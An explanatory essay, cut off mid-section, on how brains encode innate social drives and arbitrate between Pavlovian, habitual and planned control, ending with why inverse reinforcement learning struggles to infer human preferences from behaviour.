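Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), "I think it's actually really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires." This is the hardest problem for any account of innate drives. A desire for food that smells good is easy to understand, because a smell is a chemical and genes can connect a sensor for it to the dopamine neurons. But people also care a great deal about their standing with others, which no sensor detects. The brain has to infer it from tone of voice, gossip, who got invited and many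 other cues.

Someone giving a talk may feel awful for the rest of the day because a colleague she admires frowned at one of her slides. Her genes contain no information about slides or colleagues, so it is hard to see how an inherited circuit could find the neurons that represent this colleague. It would have the same difficulty finding the neurons that represent the idea of a descendant.

Sutskever considered and rejected the idea that genes might pick out a location in the cortex and reward whatever happens there. Most cortical regions lie in roughly the same place in everyone, but they can move. Patel pointed out that in people born blind, other senses take over the area that normally handles vision. Sutskever added that some children lose half their brain to surgery and still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. A reward tied to a fixed location would be lost or misdirected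 in these people, and there is no sign that they stop caring what others think.

### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor finds the right neurons, so the inherited circuits never have to. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, used the example of a spider to explain the idea in Patel's *Adam Marblestone*, another interview in the same series.

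Suppose a small dark thing scuttles towards a child. The superior colliculus detects it, and cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem make the child flinch. The flinch comes with a negative reward. So far everything is innate, and the system responds only to small dark things that move fast.

Elsewhere, perhaps in the amygdala or striatum, a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Byrnes calls such a group a Thought Assessor. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, most of them useless for this prediction. Whether or not the child flinches, the outcome is used to correct the group's prediction. Connections from neurons that helped to predict the flinch grow stronger, and the others fade. This is ordinary learning from examples, in which the innate reaction provides the right answers.

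The useful inputs will include whichever neurons have come to represent spiders. These neurons are active when the child sees a spider, reads about one or hears the word. So when her brother says "there's a spider on your back", the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch, even though she hasn't seen the spider. The hypothalamus receives the signal "flinch likely", which it can use without any concept of a spider or a brother. She shudders and learns to avoid the shed where her brother found the spider.

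On Byrnes's account, the prediction doesn't fade, even if there was never a spider, because the steering subsystem corrects the Thought Assessor only when it has evidence of its own. Otherwise it accepts the prediction. The child then shudders because the Thought Assessor predicted she would, and since the prediction has come true, nothing corrects it.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different innate signal, such as goosebumps, tears or the taste of salt. One of them predicts how good or bad things will be overall. An experiment with rats suggests that this overall prediction would not be enough by itself. The rats learned that a certain cue meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, which they hated. Researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the rats saw the cue, they went to it eagerly, though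 they had not tasted salt since getting the drugs. All their experience with the cue had been bad, but a rat that separately predicted the taste of salt could combine that prediction with its new need and immediately treat the cue as good.

In the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone applies the theory to shame, using the example of someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. A Thought Assessor has learned which thoughts come before the innate shame reaction, and these now include the thought that this scientist has a low opinion of them.

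The shame example is less satisfying than the spider example because it's unclear what innately triggers shame, before any predictor can learn from it. Marblestone suggests that the steering subsystem has rough ways of detecting faces, friendliness and status, so an angry face or a raised voice might be an early trigger. A lot of learning would still be needed to get from there to a colleague's view of a slide, and Byrnes's ideas about which circuits are involved are still sketchy. The best-developed social example is laughter. Byrnes suggests that it begins as a reaction to mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe situation, as when someone tickles a baby. A child's predictor can then extend it to peekaboo, and later to jokes. Researchers have found circuits for something like laughter in tickled rats.

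### How strong is the evidence?

Asterisk lists several findings in support. Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song, then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the error signals are suppressed and it stops adjusting its song. This is strong evidence that a brain can reward a match with something it has learned, since no bird is born with the older bird's song in memory. It doesn't show that the bird learned the match by predicting an innate reaction, which is the distinctive part of Byrnes's theory.

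Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. So even a tiny brain uses separate signals to train separate parts. Byrnes's theory depends on this, because a predictor of tears and a predictor of goosebumps have to learn from different corrections. But flies learn mostly about things such as smells, which are very different from reputations.

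Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and prompt a lonely mouse to seek company. The researchers call this "social homeostasis", a need for company that builds up and is satisfied much like hunger. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different circuit in the same region that controls mating by combining a mouse's internal drive with social contact. These studies make it much more plausible that some social wants are as innate as hunger. However, a mouse may recognise company by simple cues such as touch and smell, in which case its need for company is no harder to explain than its hunger.

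Simple innate cues can also lead a learner to complicated concepts. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and two colleagues demonstrated this with a computer model of an infant that detects when one object makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. People usually look towards hands, so it can then learn to judge where they are looking. Nobody had to build in the concept of a hand or a gaze. The model shows that such a process can work, but not that babies use it. It also doesn't explain how a learner comes to care what people think, which takes more than knowing where they look.

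No one has yet identified a Thought Assessor in a brain and shown that an innate reaction trained it. Marblestone, who admires the theory, calls it very speculative and "far from validated in its details". The theory deserves attention mainly because it gives a workable answer to Sutskever's question that requires only a fixed reaction and a predictor.

### Could culture produce shame instead?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion gives a reason to doubt Sutskever's strongly held view that social desires are innate. According to Barrett, people have a general sense of how their body is doing, pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated, and they interpret it with concepts they learn from others. She argues that they are not born with a circuit for each emotion. In her account, someone whose face goes hot and stomach sinks after giving a bad talk feels shame because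 they grew up with that concept. The Malay word *malu* covers what English divides into shame, embarrassment and shyness, so a Malay speaker might not divide the experience in the same way.

This explains what shame is but not why disapproval feels bad. Someone who thinks emotions are learned could say the bad feeling comes from childhood. Babies depend on other people for food and comfort, and an angry parent often means less of both. A child could learn that disapproval is bad the same way a monkey learns that a light is good.

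Nearly everyone cares about their social standing, including people with all sorts of unusual mental conditions, and this is Sutskever's best argument that the desire is innate. But nearly everyone also spent years depending on other people, so a learned desire could be just as widespread. Stronger evidence is that learned rewards usually fade when they stop predicting other rewards, while adults still care about the opinions of strangers they will never meet again. Even this isn't conclusive, since approval leads to other rewards often enough in ordinary life to sustain a learned desire.

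Learning alone does not explain the simplest social desire, the desire for physical contact. Harry Harlow raised infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother for most of the day even when only the wire one gave milk, so they had not learned to like contact by getting food from it.

The patients who felt shame when doctors stimulated the hypothalamus look like good evidence for Byrnes. Barrett could reply that the current produced an unpleasant bodily feeling, which the patients called shame. Byrnes could partly agree, since the concept of shame is also learned on the two-subsystem view, and one innate reaction may lie behind several English words. They would still disagree about how specific the innate signals are. Barrett's theory needs only a few general ones, such as unpleasantness and agitation, while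 Byrnes's needs at least some that concern other people in particular.

Experiments on mice could help decide between them. If researchers silenced a mouse's loneliness neurons from birth, the mouse might still learn that its cage-mates bring warmth. But if Byrnes's theory is right, it should never seek them out for their company alone.

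## How competing drives and decision systems produce one action

A mouse can be hungry, thirsty and lonely at once. These drives make food, water and company rewarding, but the mouse can't go after all three at the same time, so its brain has to choose one. People have the same problem with far more options. They also do things they know are mistakes even while doing them, which would be odd if a single system made every decision.

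### Pavlovian responses, habits and plans

A man walking to his mother's house for breakfast passes the bakery where he usually buys a roll. The smell makes his mouth water, and he turns towards the window. This is a Pavlovian response, an innate reaction to a cue that predicts something good or bad. Learning determines which cues produce the reaction, but the animal reacts whether or not reacting does any good. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* gives the example of a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell because it has learned that the bell predicts food, not because it has learned that salivating will get it anything.

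The man's hand is already on the door because opening it has gotten him a roll on many other mornings. This is a habit, an action that a situation triggers because it brought rewards there before. According to *Motivational control of habits*, the hallmark of a habit is that it doesn't change when the value of the reward changes.

Then he remembers that his mother has been cooking since seven and will be hurt if he isn't hungry, so he walks on. This time he has planned. He used a model of what leads to what to predict the consequences of going in, and compared them with those of walking past.

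Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to the brain call habits "model-free" and planning "model-based". A habit needs only a stored value for each action, whereas planning requires recalculating that value from the action's predicted consequences.

Habitual and planned actions can look the same, so researchers tell them apart by making the reward less desirable. They teach a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets, then either let it fill up on the pellets or make it ill after it eats them. They then give the rat the lever again but deliver no food, so that it can't learn anything new about pressing. A rat that plans should press less, because it predicts pellets it no longer wants, while a rat acting from habit should press as often as before.

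Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training. If researchers damage the dorsolateral striatum, a rat still learns the task, but its pressing never becomes a habit. If they damage a certain part of the prefrontal cortex, the rat acts as if from habit even after moderate training. So the two kinds of control depend on different brain regions, and either can take over when the other fails.

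### Letting the less uncertain system decide

The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan asked why a brain would have both systems and how it chooses between them when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), they proposed that each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the brain acts on the less uncertain one.

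The two systems' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes good use of experience, since one new fact about the pellets changes the value of every action that leads to them. But each step of looking ahead takes time and memory and introduces errors. A stored value is easy to look up but slow to learn, because learning works backward from the reward one step at a time. The rat first learns that the food tray is good, and only later that the lever is good because it leads to the tray.

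Here are some invented uncertainties for a rat that has to press a lever and then go to the tray.

| Action | Planning | Habit | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, after a little training | 0.020 | 0.030 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training | 0.012 | 0.010 | Habit |
| Tray, after long training | 0.008 | 0.010 | Planning |

Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so planning remains accurate there. Real rats also seem to stay sensitive to the spoiled pellets when they go to the tray, though Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is more limited. Planning also continues to control lever pressing if the rat can choose between two actions that lead to two different foods. The rat's experience is then spread over more possibilities, so it has less data on each, and planning works better with scarce data.

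Once each action has a winning value *Q*, the model picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(*βQ*). The number *β* sets how strongly the choice favours the action with the highest value. If pressing is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0.5 and *β* is 4, the rat presses with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or about 88%. If the pellets become worthless while planning is in control, the value of pressing falls to 0 and the probability to about 12%. If habit is in control, the value of pressing doesn't change, so the probability stays at about 88%.

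In Daw and colleagues' model, the planning and habit systems both select actions to obtain the same rewards, and habit takes over when it is likely to be the better guide to them. By contrast, a popular view in economics is that impulsive emotions interfere with a rational planner.

### Doubts about the division

Daw and colleagues kept the two systems strictly separate to simplify the model, but said that the real ones are intertwined. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that most later work still assumed the two systems compute values independently and the brain adds the results. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, Moran, Keramati and colleagues found signs of closer cooperation. Their participants did not know at first which of several lotteries they had chosen. When later events showed which one it was,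 the planning system's conclusion guided which lottery the habit system credited with the win. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that collaboration fits the data better than competition. A driver, for instance, may plan a trip to the airport and leave the gear changes to habit.

The evidence that people mix habit and planning comes largely from the two-step task, which Collins and Cockburn (2020) describe in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*. A participant chooses A or B. A usually leads to one screen and B to another, but occasionally each leads to the other's screen. The participant then makes a second choice there, which may bring a reward. Suppose A leads to B's usual screen and the participant wins. Someone acting from habit will tend to choose A again because it came before the win, whereas a planner will switch to B because it is more likely to lead back to that screen.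 Healthy adults had always seemed to do some of both.

Todd Hare and Carolina Feher da Silva used a task of this kind to study habits and got results that neither system could explain. As they recount in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they suspected that participants had misunderstood the task. They replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects, and the evidence of habit disappeared. Their paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), shows that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can seem to be combining habit and planning.

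Collins and Cockburn list other ways to mistake one system for the other. A rat that plans, but hasn't registered that the pellets now disgust it, will keep pressing the lever as if from habit. A person who repeats a choice after a win and changes it after a loss is relying on short-term memory, but the usual analysis may classify this as habit.

Long training shifts rats from planning to habit, and researchers have also found it hard to reproduce this shift in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025) examined a different test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and it didn't reveal habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) warn that if the experimenter doesn't spoil the reward thoroughly enough, a planned action will look like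 a habit. These results make it risky to label any particular human choice as planned or habitual, but they don't undermine the experiments in which brain damage separated the two systems in rats.

### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pavlovian responses are easiest to see when they leave the animal worse off. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a disc on the wall of a pigeon's box for a few seconds, then delivered grain regardless of what the pigeon did. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of 70 pigeons still pecked the disc at least once in 160 trials.

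A year later, David and Harriet Williams added one rule, which was that pecking the lit disc turned off the light and stopped the grain from coming. A pigeon that did nothing would get grain every time. Most of the pigeons kept pecking, less than before but enough to lose a substantial share of their food. According to Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, only one bird in the first experiment collected more than 90% of the grain.

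The pigeons could not learn to stop pecking, but they could learn from the consequences where to peck. In a further experiment, the Williamses lit a second disc at the same time as the first, and the birds could peck this one without losing anything. The pigeons moved most of their pecks to the harmless disc, and when the experimenters swapped the two discs' roles without warning, the birds soon switched.

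Pigeons may peck because they like turning the light off. Barry Schwartz tested this by leaving the light on after a peck while still cancelling the grain. *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* reports that the birds still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. In a similar test elsewhere, though, three of four pigeons stopped.

Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that long pecks became more or less common depending on their consequences, while short pecks did not. They proposed that short pecks come from the bird's normal way of feeding. That fits the Pavlovian explanation well, since it suggests that two systems controlled the same beak. An experiment with chicks supports the idea that such responses are innate. Researchers force-fed the chicks from hatching, so they had never approached or pecked at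 food. When a light predicted food, the chicks still approached it and made feeding movements, and when it predicted water, they made drinking movements.

Federico Sanabria and colleagues, however, used a slightly different procedure and saw pecking fall to about the level of birds whose light no longer predicted food. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that pigeons differ in how strongly cues control them. Their model adds the weighted value of planned actions to the weighted attraction of objects that predict food. Simulated birds kept pecking when attraction had a weight of 0.9 and learned to stop when it had a weight of 0.2. In the model, the conflict might never end because each time the bird holds back, grain follows the light, which makes the light more attractive and the next peck more likely.

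But Lesaint and colleagues chose these weights by hand to match the results. It would also be quite a coincidence if nearly all the pigeons in one laboratory were of one kind and those in another were of the other. The difference in procedure may matter more than the researchers allow.

### Chicks that chase their food away

In *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986), Wayne Hershberger tested 40 hungry chicks in a straight alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For 20 of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far, so they had to walk away from the food to reach it. Walking 10 centimetres towards the cup widened the gap by 10 centimetres, and walking 10 centimetres away narrowed it by the same amount. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as the chick, so walking towards it worked, but slowly.

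For half of the chicks in each group, only the cup moved, and for the rest, the whole visible surroundings moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food.

| What moved | Reached food when cup moved half as far | Reached food when cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Cup alone | 99% | 35% |
| Cup and surroundings | 94% | 22% |

The chicks that failed were quick and eager, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the machinery off on the last day, nearly all the chicks reached the food straight away.

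Researchers often cite this as a conflict between a Pavlovian urge to approach food and learning that walking away would get it. Hershberger instead argued that a chick chooses what to approach but not how to move its legs, which automatically make whatever movements normally make the chosen object look larger. The apparatus reversed the effect of walking, so every correction made the error worse. The chicks were also only a few days old and had hardly walked anywhere before, so many of them may never have learned that walking away would get them the food, in which case the urge had no learning to conflict with.

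Two of Hershberger's observations suggest that some chicks did learn it. When only the cup moved, most chicks discovered that they could walk to a piece of shiny tape on the wall, where the cup would meet them. As they got better at this, they began to turn to the food too early and chased it away again. One chick in the harder condition found the food on all but 6 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the wall with its head held high, looking at the tape above the cup. Whenever it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup like the others. We would expect both observations if the sight of food could override something the chick had learned.

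People have a milder version of this problem. Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues found that many people struggle to learn to earn a reward by not pressing a button.

### When a nearer reward wins

Planning can also go wrong because of how people value rewards at different distances in time. In one widely used formula, a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days is now worth:

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

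The number *k* sets how steeply value falls with delay. This pattern is called hyperbolic discounting, and the psychologist James Mazur developed the formula for it from experiments with pigeons. One example is a choice between 50 now and 100 in five days, with *k* = 1 per day. That rate is far steeper than most people's discounting of money, but it makes the arithmetic easy.

| Wait for the 50 | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100, five days later | Choice |
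|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50/1 = 50 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 | 50 |
| 4 days | 50/5 = 10 | 100/10 = 10 | Either |
| 10 days | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/16 = 6.25 | 100 |

Ten days ahead, she intends to wait for the later reward of 100. Once the reward of 50 is less than four days away, she prefers it, although neither reward has changed. Exponential discounting, in which value falls by a fixed percentage for each day of delay, never produces this reversal. Adding ten days to both delays shrinks both values by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

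Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that the formula could have a sensible origin, even though the reversal looks irrational. A promised reward may disappear before it arrives. If the daily risk of losing it is known and constant, exponential discounting is correct. If the risk is unknown, and the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with average *k*, the chance that the reward survives *D* days is exactly 1/(1 + *kD*).

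Sozou's explanation accounts for the shape of the curve but not the change of mind. If both rewards are still on offer after ten days, somebody who discounts for his reason should infer that the risk is probably low. The 100 should then be worth about 69 to her, which is still more than 50.

The formula also doesn't explain every kind of procrastination. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes how Mazur offered pigeons a choice between making 5 pecks after 6 seconds and making more pecks after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks to postpone the work. If unpleasantness is proportional to the number of pecks, the formula predicts they would accept at most about 17, whatever the value of *k*.

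### Reasoning well and deciding badly

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who could hardly run his own life, though his planning seemed intact. Elliot, as Damasio calls him in *Descartes' Error* (1994), had a good job and a family before surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue from the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. His intelligence, memory and language remained normal or better. But after the operation he might spend an afternoon at work deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He lost his job, went into business with a man his friends had warned him about, and went bankrupt.

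In the laboratory Elliot could think of many ways to handle a social problem and predict what each would lead to, but he remarked afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. He also described the collapse of his life without distress, and said that things that once moved him no longer did. Damasio concluded that ordinary decisions depend on "somatic markers", bodily feelings that past experience has attached to options, which steer people away from bad options before they have reasoned about them. He thought Elliot lacked these markers, so none of the consequences he predicted seemed better or worse to him.

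Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara devised the Iowa gambling task to test this. Players take cards from four decks. Each card from decks A and B wins 100 dollars, but every ten cards also bring penalties totalling 1,250 dollars, for a net loss of 250. Each card from decks C and D wins only 50 dollars, but the penalties for every ten cards total 250, for a net gain of 250. Healthy players gradually came to prefer C and D, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing A and B.

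In a 1997 version, Bechara and colleagues measured how much the players sweated and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. Before healthy players could say which decks were bad, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to take a card from one. The patients didn't sweat in anticipation, and some kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were worse.

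The psychologists Tiago Maia and James McClelland thought the questions had been too vague. In 2004 they repeated the task with healthy players but asked for details, such as a rating of each deck and an estimate of its average gain or loss. Players who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified their choices, and players often knew which decks were better even when they didn't choose them. So the task doesn't show that feelings guide people before conscious knowledge does.

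Maia and McClelland also suggested that the patients failed because people with this kind of damage find it hard to reverse an early preference. The bad decks begin with several wins and no penalties, so players learn to prefer them and then have to switch. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the penalties came early. Patients with similar damage then did about as well as healthy players.

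Elliot's troubles were real, regardless of what the gambling task measures. But his case can't show that a lack of emotion caused his bad decisions, because the same brain damage may have impaired both his emotions and his decision-making.

### Genes with conflicting interests

The evolutionary biologist David Haig argues that a person's genes don't always share a single interest. All the conflicts described above could arise even if they did.

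Suppose a mother has children by different fathers. A gene that her baby inherited from her has a one-in-two chance of also being in the baby's half-sibling, while a gene from the baby's father has almost no chance of being there. If the baby demands more milk, it gains *b* and its half-sibling loses *c*. The gene from the mother does better only if *b* > *c*/2, while the gene from the father does better whenever *b* > 0. If *b* is positive but less than *c*/2, the demand helps the gene from the father and harms the gene from the mother.

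This would make no difference if genes acted the same way whichever parent they came from. Most do, but some are "imprinted", meaning that a chemical mark from the mother or father keeps one copy silent. In mice, the active copy of a gene for a growth factor comes from the father, while the active copy of a gene that removes that growth factor comes from the mother. Haig's theory predicts this arrangement, with the father's gene promoting growth and the mother's restraining it.

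Some imprinted genes are active in the brain, and Haig suggests that they could give a person conflicting motives. Babies with Prader-Willi syndrome, who lack certain active genes from the father, suck weakly, as his theory predicts. Later in childhood they become insatiably hungry, which needs a further explanation. Haig proposes that extra appetite for other food demands less of the mother than suckling does. That is possible, but a theory that can explain both too little appetite and too much is hard to test with this disorder.

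At most about 1% of human genes are imprinted. The rest usually gain from the survival of the whole body, so selection on them should favour ways of limiting the damage from genetic conflict. Such conflict is a well-supported explanation for some features of growth before birth, but it is still a guess as an explanation of why somebody is torn between dessert and a diet. Two decision systems with different information would produce the same feeling.

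### Can one number represent many drives?

An animal with many drives and decision systems still has to do one thing, which might suggest that its brain turns everything into a single score. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This reward is a single number, which they say can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

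Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a brain's objectives can't be reduced to one number. One of their arguments is mathematical. For example, an animal that lacks 10 units each of food and water might have three ways to spend the day.

| Plan | Food gained | Water gained |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the fruit tree | 10 | 0 |
| Stay at the stream | 0 | 10 |
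| Walk between them | 4 | 4 |

If food has weight *w* and water has weight 1 − *w*, the plans score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so no weighting makes the animal walk between the tree and the stream, even though that may be the only plan that keeps it alive.

This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. Keramati and Gutkin's rule also produces one number, by rewarding an animal for getting closer to its set points. With the same settings as before (*n* = 4 and *m* = 2), the animal starts at a distance of √20,000, or about 141, from its set points. Staying at the tree or the stream reduces this to 100, for a reward of 41. Walking between them leaves the animal 6 units short of each set point, at a distance of about 51, for a reward of 90.

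Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence from the brain. Separate circuits handle pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days. Part of the prefrontal cortex may compare different goods on something like a common scale, but their relative values change with the animal's needs, so food is worth more when the animal is hungry. Silver and colleagues could accept this, since a reward function can take hunger into account.

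The stronger argument is that a learner given only a total reward can't tell how much came from food and how much from safety, so it has to start again when its needs change. The rats that suddenly craved salt did not have to start again, which suggests they had learned about the taste separately.

Both sides are compatible with Byrnes's view that the brain makes many separate predictions but combines them to choose. Somebody deciding between the sofa and the gym has to weigh comfort against health, and Byrnes knows of no sensible way to do so without an overall score. A single score need not let one drive dominate the rest. If the reward is log(hours spent eating) + log(hours spent with friends), then four hours of each scores higher than seven of one and one of the other, because log 16 is more than log 7. Silver and colleagues therefore have a good case about the moment of choice, and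 Vamplew and colleagues about what the brain needs to learn beforehand.

### Kluge or good engineering?

In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy solution that works well enough, because evolution can't scrap an old design and start again. It could only add deliberate reasoning to older, reflexive systems, which still take over when people are tired or distracted. Even the smell of pastry can override a deliberate plan, a flaw that a competent engineer would have avoided.

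Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who study human reasoning with computer models, defend an approach called resource rationality, which judges a way of deciding by the rewards it brings minus the time and effort it uses. Suppose planning would raise the expected reward of a choice from 6 to 7 but use time and effort worth 2. Habit is then better. If the stakes were ten times higher, planning would raise the reward from 60 to 70 for the same time and effort, and would be better than habit. A mixture of systems that looks clumsy may therefore be close to the best that a brain with limited time and energy could do. Daw and colleagues' model belongs to this tradition, since it has two systems only because perfect planning would take too much computation.

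Resource rationality predicts that people will plan more when planning is more worthwhile. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter* with 140 students who chose between spaceships in two pairs. In each pair, one ship flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one. The treasure on each planet changed slowly. A student who found plenty of treasure on the red planet with one pair could use that knowledge with the other pair only by planning, which meant thinking about where each ship went.

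For half of the students, the same pair usually came up again on the next turn, so repeating a successful choice worked well. For the rest, the pairs usually alternated. All the students then played a second phase in which repeats and alternations were equally common. Those who had seen more alternation planned more in that phase, although nobody had told them about the difference. The effect was modest, at 0.4 standard deviations, but the benefit of planning was also small in Held and colleagues' simulations, so the students had picked up on something subtle.

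This result supports the view that people have both habits and plans because having both is good engineering. Pavlovian responses are harder to explain this way. Hershberger's chicks kept running for a hundred trials, which saved them neither time nor energy. Lesaint and colleagues reply that such situations are rare in nature, where approaching a sign of food is nearly always right and an animal that reacts fast may catch prey that a slower one would miss. Selection responds only to average effects, so it could have favoured an urge to approach even if that urge fails badly in a laboratory.

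That reply makes the two readings more compatible than they first seem, because a rule can be good on average and still lack an off switch that any engineer would have included. But resource rationality can easily explain too much. Anyone can defend any mistake by supposing that avoiding it would have done more harm, so the defence is convincing only when someone has measured that harm. For the pigeons, someone would have to measure how much food a bird loses in the wild if it hesitates before it pecks.

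## Why human objectives are hard to read off human behaviour

Other people see only the behaviour that a brain's drives and decision systems produce, so anyone who wants software to pursue what people pursue might hope to infer those goals from what people do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function it serves. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested that solving it could reveal what a natural system is optimising.

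Suppose a man walks past one café every morning to reach another that is five minutes further on. If he plans perfectly and each minute of walking has a reward of −1, the reward for the coffee at the far café must be at least 5 higher than at the near one. It could be 6 higher, or 60. A reward function that gives 0 for everything, including walking, also fits, because every choice is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a single answer, but the man's behaviour doesn't show that it is the right one.

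Suppose a man walks five extra minutes to reach a café farther away. If roadworks turn the five minutes into eight and he stops at the nearer café instead, an observer can infer that the farther one is worth between five and eight minutes of extra walking to him. This inference works only if he plans perfectly. If he goes to the farther café out of habit, he may keep going despite the roadworks, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he strongly prefers its coffee. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assuming something about how the two are related.

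### A dieter eats cake

How much does that assumption matter? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that without it any reward function at all is possible. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The planner *p* contains all the person's good sense, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour *π*, and has to work out both *p* and the reward function *R*. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, since one planner ignores the reward function and always produces *π*.

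Take a woman who says she is on a diet, and who orders cake after dinner when she could have had fruit. Most people would say that she wants to lose weight and gave in to temptation. These accounts fit what she did equally well:

| Account of the dieter | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner who wants cake | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward |
| Perfectly bad planner who wants to avoid cake | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward |
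| Creature of reflex with no goal | 0 | 0 | Eats cake when there is cake |

More observations don't rule out any of these three explanations. If she threw away all her biscuits on Sunday and ate the cake on Tuesday, the perfect planner wanted to do both, the perfectly bad planner wanted the reverse on both days, and the creature of reflex has one more reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations would add no information.

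This would be a serious problem for a machine meant to help her. Suppose serving the cake scores 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and withholding it scores the opposite. A machine that guesses wrong scores 2 less than it could have. If it tosses a coin, it scores 1 less on average, whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

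### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the sensible account of the dieter is a program a million bits long that produces her behaviour. Adding an instruction to give a reward of 1 for whatever the program does, and to choose the highest reward, turns it into the account of a perfect planner who wanted everything she did, including the cake. If the instruction takes 50 bits, this absurd account is at most 1,000,050 bits long. The other two accounts need similarly short additions. Another short addition could reverse every reward in the sensible account and have the planner reverse them back, which gives the same behaviour from somebody who wants the opposite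 of what we thought.

So the absurd accounts are never much longer than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann think they are shorter, because a sensible account has to include how far each choice was a mistake. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would need a figure for each such bias, and the behaviour alone doesn't determine those figures.

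Much of the argument depends on this last step, which is a conjecture. A strict preference for short programs typically halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so if the sensible account were 50 bits shorter than its rivals, it would be far more probable than any of them. But a gap that small can also come from the choice of programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose the right one.

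### Assuming more about how people plan

The usual remedy is to assume that people are rational apart from some random noise. On this assumption, they choose better options more often, according to the same formula that Daw and colleagues used to turn values into choices. If the dieter picks cake over fruit on nine evenings out of ten, and *β* is 1, the formula implies that cake is worth about 2.2 more to her than fruit. This treats the one evening of fruit as the mistake. More evenings like these would only strengthen that conclusion, because the formula allows only for random mistakes and hers are systematic.

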